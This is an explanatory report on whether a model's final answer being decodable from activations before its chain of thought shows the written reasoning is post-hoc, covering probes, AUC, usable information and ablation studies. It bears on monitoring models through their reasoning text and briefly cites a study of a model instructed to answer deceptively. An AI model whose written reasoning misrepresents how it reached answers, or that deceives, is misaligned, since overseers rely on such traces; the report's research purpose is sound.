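# Why an answer being decodable before reasoning does not prove the reasoning is post-hoc

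## The early answer and the argument built on it

Given a hard question, a large language model, which is a program that continues text, will often write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it states a final answer. These steps look like an account of how the model reached the answer. If they are, people can check the model's reasoning by reading them, which is much easier than interpreting the huge number of values the model computes internally. If the model had already settled on its answer before writing the steps, the reasoning is called post-hoc, and reading it is much less useful.

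Several research groups have found that a simple statistical tool can predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model has written any reasoning. The prediction works well for many kinds of question. Some conclude that the model had already decided and that the written steps just justify the decision. That conclusion depends on further assumptions, and identifying them requires knowing what a model computes at each moment.

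### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph of reasoning takes a hundred or more repetitions. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

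Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds something to it. The running vector at each position in the text is called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes it as the model's evolving understanding of one token. It starts without context, so "bank" could mean a lender or the side of a river, and gains context as it passes through the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Gemma-3-4B-it, the small open model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) study in *MicroLens*, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

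Every layer has a part that works on each position separately and a part, called attention, that moves information between positions. If "water" and "mud" come before "bank" in a sentence, attention can bring information from them to "bank" and so identify it as a riverbank. Attention only moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vectors over the question contain nothing from the reasoning the model writes afterwards. For the same reason, only the last token of a prompt can draw on the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look at the last token for any computation that depends on the full input.

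Within one run of the model, information only moves up through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. The model can get past this limit by writing, because each token it writes becomes input to the next run. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore treats the chain of thought as working memory and argues that the longest sequences of reasoning steps must pass through the text at some point.

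Zahedi and colleagues ask a model to name the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands, and to reason step by step. They use a lens, a tool that translates a vector from an intermediate layer into the words it would predict. At the question mark, before the model has written "Australia", the lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34 onward.

### What a probe is and what AUC measures

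A vector of 2,560 numbers marks a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in such spaces. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, the further a vector lies along the "furriness" direction, the more strongly the model represents the input as furry. A probe is a small classifier used to find such a direction.

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions and saves the vector at one chosen token and layer. The model then finishes its reply, and the researcher labels the vector with the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. The researcher uses some of the questions to find the direction in which vectors that preceded a "yes" differ from those that preceded a "no", and tests the probe on the rest.

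Probes are usually scored by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe gives a randomly picked "yes" case a higher score than a randomly picked "no" case. Suppose three "yes" cases score 0.30, 0.22 and 0.10, and three "no" cases score 0.15, 0.02 and −0.05. The "yes" case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.10 against 0.15), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Unlike accuracy, which is the share of cases a probe gets right, AUC doesn't require a cut-off between "yes" and "no".

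An answer is decodable if a specified type of probe predicts it better than a specified baseline. The baseline can be guessing or a stronger one, such as a classifier that is given only the words of the prompt. An early answer is one that is decodable before the reasoning begins or well before it ends.

### The probe at the colon

The clearest example comes from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which used five small open models: two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and three Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. All five are instruction-tuned, meaning developers trained them to follow requests. They are not "reasoning models", a newer type that developers train specifically to deliberate at length before answering.

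The models answered yes/no questions from four tasks:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence contain something from the wrong period? In one, Ralph speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima.
- Logical deduction: given clues about the order of, say, three books on a shelf, does a statement about them hold?
- Social chemistry: is an action appropriate? "Keeping things clean" is one of the actions.
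- Sports understanding: is a sentence about sport plausible, for example "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up"?

Each prompt began with four worked examples of reasoning about the task, followed by the question, its two options, (A) and (B), and the words "Let's think step by step:". The researchers shuffled which letter stood for "yes" and labelled each reply by its meaning, so a probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for one letter. Each task had 500 questions for training and 500 for testing. The model sampled its replies at a temperature of 0.7, so each involved a fair amount of chance.

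The probe was placed at the colon, the last token before the reasoning, which has access through attention to everything before it. At that point the model has to predict the first word of the reasoning, so the immediate task doesn't require a "yes" or a "no".

The probe itself is about as simple as a probe can be. For each layer, take the average vector over the training questions that ended in "yes" and subtract the average over those that ended in "no":

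$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The result, **w**, is a direction that points from the typical "no" to the typical "yes". A test question with vector **x** then gets as its score the cosine similarity between the two, which measures how closely they point the same way, whatever their lengths:

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{w}}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

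For example, if the activations had two dimensions instead of thousands, and the "yes" average were (3, 1) and the "no" average (1, 2), then **w** would be (2, −1). A new question at (4, 1) would score 0.76 and one at (1, 3) would score −0.14, so the probe would rank the first as more likely to be a "yes". Because **w** is just the difference between two averages, the probe has little capacity to compute the answer itself, so whatever it detects must already be in the activations in a fairly simple form.

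The table gives the AUC on the test questions for the best layer in each case. Choosing the layer by its test score inflates these figures slightly. The number in brackets is the change in the model's accuracy, in percentage points, when it writes out its reasoning instead of answering immediately.

| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social chemistry | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.688 (−0.2) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) |
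| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.878 (+24.2) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.707 (+3.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.690 (+10.8) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.778 (+10.2) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) |

The probes are close to perfect on anachronisms and social chemistry, good on sports, and mediocre on logical deduction, where they score from 0.688 to 0.878. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each task needs written reasoning. Logical deduction benefits most from it on average, so they suggest that the model computes its answer while writing the reasoning, and that little of the answer can be decoded at the colon.

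This is reasonable as a comparison between tasks, but it doesn't hold within the logical deduction column. Gemma 2 9B gains 24.2 points from written reasoning, far more than any other model, and has the highest AUC of the five. Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the lowest AUC, probably because it is bad at these puzzles with or without reasoning (about 62% correct), so many of its answers are close to random and hard to predict from the colon. A low AUC may therefore mean either that the answer forms during the written reasoning or that the answer is erratic.

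On anachronisms, the probe predicts Qwen 2.5 7B's final answers perfectly to three decimals, but the model's accuracy rises from 75.2% to 87.0% when it reasons in writing. The direct-answer prompt had different instructions and worked examples, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that written reasoning contributes nothing whenever the final answer is perfectly predictable.

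Two results in the table are evidence for the early answer. The first is that the probe predicts what the model will say, even when the model is wrong. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gets only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right when it reasons in writing, yet the probe predicts its answers with a score of 0.988. A probe that had picked up the correct answer instead would score much lower, because this model so often gives a different one. Some of the misses may be replies that the researchers' software could not parse, but nearly all of them would have to be for that to explain the result.

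The vector at the colon exists before the program samples any of the reasoning, so it cannot reflect which tokens will be sampled. If different samples often led to different answers, no probe at the colon could score near 1. Probes do score near 1 on anachronisms and social chemistry, so the answer there hardly depends on which of its usual chains of thought the model writes. This is the best support in these data for calling the answer settled, but it covers only reasoning the model would write without intervention, all of which may lead to the same answer.

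### How far the finding extends

Zahedi and colleagues looked for the answer word with lenses instead of a trained probe, on 258 questions that Gemma-3-4B-it had answered correctly. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first anywhere before the first token of reasoning. The answer was readable for 89 to 92% of questions that need one fact, depending on the lens, and for 39 to 63% of those that need two facts or several steps. A plausible wrong answer ranked first in at most 5% of cases. On puzzles about putting objects in order, the right word ranked first in 5 to 7% of cases, less often than a wrong one.

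A model's choice of action can also be decoded before it reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a function that sets the volume, or reply without one. They tested two reasoning models on two benchmarks. Before the first reasoning token, the probes predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three.

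Results for reasoning models vary by task. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one, GPT-OSS 20B, the AUC stayed above 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower than in the other models on the remaining tasks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models. The final answer became decodable very early in the chain of thought on easy questions that mostly test recall, which they contrast with genuine reasoning on difficult graduate-level science questions.

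*Why2Speak* (2026) examines models that choose whether to act or abstain, and it found almost nothing to decode until the end of their reasoning. It uses the tougher kind of baseline, a classifier given only the text, which scored 0.631. Probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68, which is not statistically better than the baseline. At the end of the reasoning, the score rose to 0.976.

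Answers can often be decoded before the reasoning on easy questions, less consistently on harder ones, and sometimes not at all. This is roughly what we would expect if models solve short problems within their layers but need the written reasoning for long ones.

### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

Researchers use "post-hoc reasoning" in two senses, and much of the disagreement about early answers comes from sliding between them.

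One sense of "post-hoc" is about timing. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) define post-hoc reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* as reasoning "produced after a certain conclusion has already been guaranteed". Cox and colleagues likewise use the term when the model's answer is determined before the chain of thought, and call that answer "pre-committed".

In the other, causal sense, reasoning is post-hoc only if the answer was present beforehand and that early answer, instead of the reasoning, produces the final one. Cox and colleagues treat these as separate hypotheses in their experiments. The first is that the early activations encode the answer, and the second is that the direction they found influences the model's final answer.

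Reasoning can be post-hoc in the timing sense without being post-hoc in the causal sense. A pocket calculator's result is guaranteed once someone presses the keys, and anyone who knows the multiplication table can predict it, but the circuits still compute it. The outcome of a chain of thought could likewise be certain in advance because the steps will reliably produce it. Similarly, a person might remember that 17 times 6 is 102 but still work it out on paper and copy down the result. The answer they hand in then comes from the written calculation, even though they already knew it.

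Lanham and colleagues note that the model writing its reasoning before its answer does not show that the reasoning causes the answer. They add that post-hoc reasoning in their sense can even be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. If Gemma-3-4B-it gets from the opera house to Australia to Canberra inside its layers and then writes down the same two steps, it writes an accurate account after it has reached the answer.

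A study can therefore find an early answer without having evidence that it affects the final answer. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that they found the answer present before the reasoning but did not show that the model uses it. For GPT-OSS 20B on the anachronisms task, Cox and colleagues' probe predicted the final answer well, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed answers hardly more often than a random push did. The experiment therefore gave no sign that the early answer causes the final one, though they acknowledge that their method of pushing may not suit reasoning models.

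From here on, this report uses "post-hoc" in its causal sense, because that is the sense relevant to whether the reasoning text affects the answer.

### The argument step by step

The route from a successful probe to post-hoc reasoning runs as follows.

1. Activations before the reasoning predict the final answer.
2. So they contain the model's answer.
3. So the model has committed to that answer.
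4. So the early answer, and not the text, produces the final answer.

Therefore the reasoning is post-hoc.

"Committed" in step 3 means that the model would keep its answer whatever reasoning followed, at least within some stated range. A near-perfect AUC shows only that the answer is stable across the reasoning the model normally writes. To count as a commitment, the answer would also have to survive reasoning that points the other way. Cox and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning text, and described the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that it could be overturned.

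Authors rarely write out all four steps. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2025) go from the first step to the conclusion in one sentence. They present a model that reasons by running its layers several times, and compare it with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary reasoning model that writes its steps down. The task was to judge whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. A linear probe predicted Qwen's eventual answer with an AUC of 0.99, which, they write, "means the thinking process almost does not affect the results".

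Being able to decode the answer early does not mean the reasoning is post-hoc. A few paragraphs earlier, the same paper sets a better standard: a thinking process is faithful only if altering it changes the answer accordingly. According to the paper, the hidden steps of its own model cannot be altered, so it relies on observation. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking writes its steps out as text, which is easy to alter. The probe result does not show whether altering that text would have changed the answer.

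Other papers give stronger support for the conclusion. Esakkiraja and colleagues ask whether a model thinks before it decides or decides before it thinks, and they largely conclude that it decides first. Like Cox and colleagues, they supplement the probe with steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes. Steering provides evidence about step 4, which the probe does not. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, treats this literature as having established that models encode answers before they reason. That is a fair statement of step 1 for many tasks, but the paper's title already asserts step 3.

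Each step after the first can fail. Step 2 fails if the probe has picked up something that only tends to accompany the answer, such as the option the model is about to mention next. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) found that the upcoming option dominated the signal in some settings. Step 3 fails if the early answer is a guess that the reasoning can still revise. This may have happened in Jo's small experiment, where five of the six runs that ended on the right answer had at first read as leaning towards the wrong one. Step 4 fails if the written reasoning reaches the same answer independently, so that erasing the early answer would not have changed the final one.

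## Information that is present, readable or used

Step 2 of the argument is that the activations contain the answer, which can mean three things. Information about the answer is present if the activations determine the answer, however hard it would be to work out from them. It is readable if some specified, limited tool can extract it. The model uses it if changing it would change the output.

A successful probe shows that the answer, or something correlated with it, is readable from the model's activations. Concluding that the reasoning is post-hoc also requires evidence that the model uses this information.

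### Why presence proves so little

Suppose a model runs at temperature zero, so that the same prompt always produces the same reasoning and the same answer. The answer A is then a function of the prompt X. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If A is equally likely to be yes or no, its entropy, H(A), is 1 bit. The conditional entropy, H(A | X), is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows X and has unlimited computing power. Here it is zero, because that person could run the model.

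Now let R stand for the activations over the prompt. If no two prompts produce the same R, then knowing R is as good as knowing X, and

$$H(A \mid R) = H(A \mid X) = 0, \qquad I(A;R) = H(A) - H(A \mid R) = H(A)$$

The activations carry all the available information about the answer, no matter how much reasoning the question takes. Suppose a model is asked whether the 5,000th prime number ends in 1, then whether the 5,001st does, and so on. The printed question and any activations that retain its number both carry full information about each of the model's answers, even if the model needs pages of working to reach them.

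Activations seem to retain the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different last-token vectors in a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches, which they defined as vectors less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

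The determinism argument still holds when a researcher probes only the last position, because the proof concerns a single vector. An earlier vector lacks the rest of the question, so it usually leaves some uncertainty about the answer. Even at the last token, information can be present in a form that nobody knows how to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovered 20-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, but it requires the vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly says that the activations allow only one correct reconstruction of the prompt, but that computing it is difficult.

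Random sampling weakens the argument because the answer then depends on both the prompt and random draws made after the model has computed R. H(A | R) is therefore no longer zero. If the model answers "yes" to a question in nine samples out of ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and at five out of ten, one full bit remains. Very little uncertainty can have remained on the tasks where Cox and colleagues' probes were near-perfect.

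### What a limited reader can extract

Probes don't have unlimited computing power, and a good theory of what they measure should take that into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a reader. Let V be the set of prediction rules the reader may apply, for example all linear probes. Each rule f looks at R and assigns a probability to every possible answer. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

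$$H_V(A \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](A)\right]$$

The usable information is the amount by which seeing R reduces that uncertainty, compared with the best rule that ignores R:

$$I_V(R \to A) = H_V(A) - H_V(A \mid R)$$

If V includes every possible rule, this equals the ordinary information of the previous section. With a smaller V, it can be far lower. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages carry a lot of ordinary information about the opponent's plans, but almost none that a reader without the key can use. Decrypting them cannot add ordinary information, because no processing can, but it does create usable information.

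A transformer can do the same thing between one layer and the next. Suppose a vector holds two features, a and b, each 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1 (the exclusive-or function).

| a | b | Answer | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 |

Together, a and b determine the answer. But if the four cases are equally common, the average "yes" and "no" vectors are both (0.5, 0.5), so a probe built from the difference between them has direction (0, 0) and cannot distinguish the answers. No other linear probe does much better. A straight line can put at most three of the four points on the correct side, and the best linear rule for predicting probabilities outputs 50% every time. The vector carries 1 bit of information about the answer, but a linear probe that predicts probabilities can use 0 bits.

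Now suppose the next layer multiplies the two features and adds the product, ab, to the vector. The sum a + b − 2ab is 1 for every "yes" and 0 for every "no", so a linear probe can read the answer perfectly. The usable information has gone from 0 bits to 1, although the total information was 1 bit all along.

The determinism argument therefore does not explain away a high score from a simple probe. But the score depends on the probe. One as large as the model could finish the reasoning itself and would recover the model's answer to any question at temperature zero. A weak probe can instead find too little. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a vector can carry much information in total but little that is usable if the encoding is highly nonlinear. The model's later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information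 that a linear probe misses.

### A feature the output never reads

In a hypothetical model, the vector at the position where the model is about to state its answer holds two features. The first is an initial guess carried over from the question, and the second is the conclusion of the written reasoning. Positive values mean "yes" and negative values mean "no". The output weights are (0, 3), so the model's score for "yes" over "no" is three times the value of the second feature, and the guess adds nothing to it.

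| Question | Guess | Conclusion | Output score | Answer | Score with guess set to 0 | Score with conclusion set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | yes | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −3 | no | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −3 | no | −3 | 0 |

A probe that reads only the guess ranks both "yes" questions above both "no" questions, for an AUC of 1.0. Ablating the guess (removing it from the vector) changes none of the output scores, so the guess predicts the answer perfectly but plays no part in producing it. Ablating the conclusion makes every score zero and leaves the model with no preference.

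Information can even reach the output scores without affecting the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example. The correct label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the model's final vector is simply Z, and its scores for the two labels are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. It is wrong whenever Z is 1, although a probe on the final vector gets all of those cases right. Z can also be recovered from the scores, since the second is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. A claim that a model uses some information should therefore specify whether the information changes the answer or only the scores.

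### How unread information arises and how attention routes it

Transformers naturally accumulate leftover information because their layers only add to the residual stream. What one layer writes there stays unless a later layer cancels it, so a feature used in layer 5 can still be readable in layer 30, after the model has stopped using it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention such leftovers in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, as one reason why decodable information may have no effect downstream.

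The early answer at the colon also has to travel, through attention, to the position many tokens later where the model states its final answer. In simplified form, an attention head at the answer position adds this to the vector there:

$$\mathbf{o} = \sum_j \alpha_j \, W \mathbf{h}_j$$

Here **h**ⱼ is the vector at an earlier position j, W is a matrix that selects what the head copies, and the weights αⱼ, which sum to 1, determine how much comes from each position. Little or none of the information at the colon reaches the answer position if the head gives the colon almost no weight, or if W maps the relevant feature to zero. With a weight of 0.01, a feature of size 2 at the colon adds at most 0.02 to the answer position if W copies it at its original size. Even if the information arrives, later layers may not use it, as in the two-feature example.

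Information can also appear too late for later positions to read. Attention in each layer reads what earlier positions held after the previous layer, so information that first appears at the colon in the last layer can affect only the first word of the reasoning.

The early answer can also affect the final one indirectly, by influencing the words the model writes and then reads at later positions. In that case, the final answer still depends on the reasoning text.

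### The two papers behind the distinction

Researchers studying how models represent grammar made this point about probes in 2020. A common experiment then was to train a model on a language task, probe it for a property such as verb tense, and, if the probe scored well, conclude that the model relied on that property.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models always use the information that can be decoded from them. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the models for tense on new sentences, where guessing gives 50%. One typical model scored 82.8%, and the same type of model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data scored 82.9%. Results were similar when they probed for whether subjects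 and objects were singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. In a related comparison, starting the same type of model with random word vectors lowered its tense score from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, so the researchers built an artificial task to test whether a model would encode completely irrelevant information. The model had to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could tell which strings contained a c well above chance. Models with smaller vectors encoded less of this noise, which suggests that models retain irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

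These experiments show that a property can be readable when it is useless for the task, but they don't directly show that the model ignores it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model ignores a property by removing the property and observing the effect. The model was BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides.

To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the direction the probe found, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Because deleting directions can itself do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for the final layer, all in percent except for the number of directions.

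| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

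Probes could read all four properties. Removing part-of-speech information reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, while removing phrase boundaries improved it very slightly. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the property's importance, although six is too few to establish much.

The phrase result comes from a version of the test in which BERT could see the word it was predicting, which is why accuracy started at 94%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%, and removing the phrase boundaries lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did. Removing the boundaries from the middle layers had a larger effect than removing them from the last layer. So the model apparently makes slight use of phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and the information the probe finds in the final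 layer is largely left over. The method also removes only what linear probes can detect, and a removed property sometimes became easier to read again in later layers.

An unchanged output after a removal is also weaker evidence than a changed one. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may have another copy of the information or another way to compute the result.

### Brackets, truth and counting

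The cleanest recent test of this distinction in transformers comes from Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained very small models, with two layers and one attention head each, to continue sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Closing a bracket correctly requires information about the type of the most recently opened bracket that is still open. It doesn't strictly require the number of open brackets (the depth) or how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure (the distance).

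Depth and distance were both decodable, with a correlation between the probe's estimate and the true value of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Removing the depth directions had no effect on the harder versions of the task. Removing the two main distance directions also had no effect, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When the researchers blocked only the attention connection from the closing bracket's position to the bracket it had to match, accuracy on brackets that were far apart fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

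The models therefore depend on attention fetching one item from the right place, which a probe on the residual stream does not reveal. But the probes read the vectors after the last layer, when all the attention steps were complete. When Sharma and colleagues removed directions found by the probes from the calculation that decides where attention goes, the weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1 normally. Some of the damage may be unspecific, because these removals took out 8 to 32 dimensions in models with only 64. Still, the directions for depth and distance seem to affect where attention goes but to be inert after the last layer.

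A probe's direction can also mix used and unused information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUC of 0.98. The model had been told to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 16,384.

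They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features that aligned best with the probe were not the ones that most affected the model's preference.

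Removing 16 features that were high on both lists changed 12 to 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that were high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed about 1%. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's score than the shared ones did, even though removing them changed fewer of the model's answers.

Removing the probe's direction as a whole did change 18.1% of answers. The same thing happens in the two-feature example. The difference between the average "yes" and the average "no" there is (3, 2.5), which gives more weight to the guess than to the conclusion. Removing that direction from the vectors reverses the answers to questions 1 and 4 because it also removes part of the conclusion. An experimenter who saw those answers flip might attribute the change to the guess, even though the output doesn't depend on it. Steering along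 a probe's direction has the same ambiguity.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a white background. The model processes each image as a grid of patches and takes its final count from one extra position, the CLS token, which gathers information from the patches through attention. To test what the model uses, they copied a vector from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the count changed.

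In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from a patch containing a shape, but copying those patches between images had no effect. This is consistent with how late these layers are, because the patches matter only through the information the CLS token receives from them, and by then it has little or no opportunity to receive more.

Even at the right position, decodable information may not affect the answer. A probe could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token's vector in those layers didn't change the answer, and only swaps in the final layers did. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing the count into the CLS token from the patches, so what the token held in the middle layers made little difference.

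In the middle layers, by contrast, probes could recover the total count from the patches only poorly. Yet when the researchers took a shape that appeared in both images and copied its vector from the two-shape image into the one-shape image, the model's count changed from one to two. With three or four shapes, such swaps moved the count towards that of the source image, but often not all the way. The patches seem to hold partial information that later layers combine into a count, though Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary.

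A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a vector has little influence. Cox and colleagues' probes did worst on logical deduction, but the vectors for those questions might still contain partial results that the model uses as it writes, such as which of two books is further to the left.

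## Probes that read something other than the answer

Step 2 of the argument assumes that a successful probe reads the model's answer. The probe could instead be reading a feature of the question, a concept relevant to the answer, the option the model is about to mention, or a pattern the probe learned from its training data.

### Features of the question

Suppose a task asks whether actions are appropriate, and half of the questions contain a word for violence. The model ends up answering "no" to 90% of the questions with such a word and to 10% of those without one. In 100 questions, that gives:

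| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| With the word | 5 | 45 |
| Without the word | 45 | 5 |

A probe that detects only the word gives a high score to every question without it and a low score to every question with it. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways to pair a "yes" with a "no". The "yes" scores higher in 45 × 45 = 2,025 of them, the two tie in 450, and the "yes" scores lower in 25. Ties count as half, so

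$$\text{AUC} = \frac{2025 + 450/2}{2500} = 0.90$$

The probe gives every question in a row of the table the same score, so every pair within a row ties and the AUC there is 0.50. It predicts the model's answers well overall, but it cannot distinguish the five exceptions in each row from the other questions, so it is not detecting an answer.

With equal error rates in both rows, the AUC is one minus the error rate. Cox and colleagues' probe scored 0.997 for Gemma 2 2B on anachronisms, so a single feature of this kind would have to match the model's answer 99.7% of the time. One crude cue is unlikely to do that, but a linear probe can add up many, and a short sentence that mentions both an iPhone and Iwo Jima contains a lot of evidence about the answer.

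The usual check is to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the text of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats two predictors that have no access to the activations. One always picks the most common label. The other is a classifier trained on the question's words and word pairs, with more weight on those that few questions contain. The paper also tries surface features such as the question's length and whether it mentions a year. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a similar word classifier and another based only on the number of words.

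*Why2Speak* shows how much this baseline can matter. Its main model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. A probe placed before the reasoning scored 0.664, which beat the text baseline of 0.631 by less than the reported uncertainty in the scores. Without the baseline, the probe's score would look like evidence of a weak early answer.

The same test gave a very different result on a version of the model trained to give its decision immediately, with the probe scoring 0.997 and the text classifier 0.621 at the same place in the prompt. So the method can find a decision at that position when there is one. However, the main test used three-line excerpts. On complete conversations, the probe did find a modest signal beyond the text baseline before the reasoning.

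If a model's answers follow simple cues in the text, a word classifier will predict them well even if the model has decided early, so a probe that only matches this baseline doesn't settle whether the model decided early. A probe can beat the baseline without detecting an answer, because activations also carry word order and meaning, which a list of words leaves out.

A probe may read features that come from how researchers assembled their data. In *Why2Speak*, the moments that called for speaking came from specially written scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from background dialogue. A probe trained on both could succeed by telling the two kinds of text apart. When the researchers compared only examples from the same kind of scenario, the probe's score before reasoning fell close to the text baseline.

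The tool-use results of Esakkiraja and colleagues may have a similar problem. One of their two benchmarks combines a set of requests that no available tool fits with a set of straightforward requests that a tool can handle, so a probe could predict most decisions by detecting which set a request came from. In the other benchmark, the list of tools can be empty, which leaves the model nothing to call. The main probe results have no text-only baseline, so scores above 0.9 don't show whether the probe detects a decision or just a mismatch between request and tools.

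### Difficulty

It can be hard to tell from a question's wording how difficult it is for a particular model, so a text classifier may miss this. The best evidence on difficulty comes from probes that predict whether the model's attempt will succeed, rather than which answer it will give.

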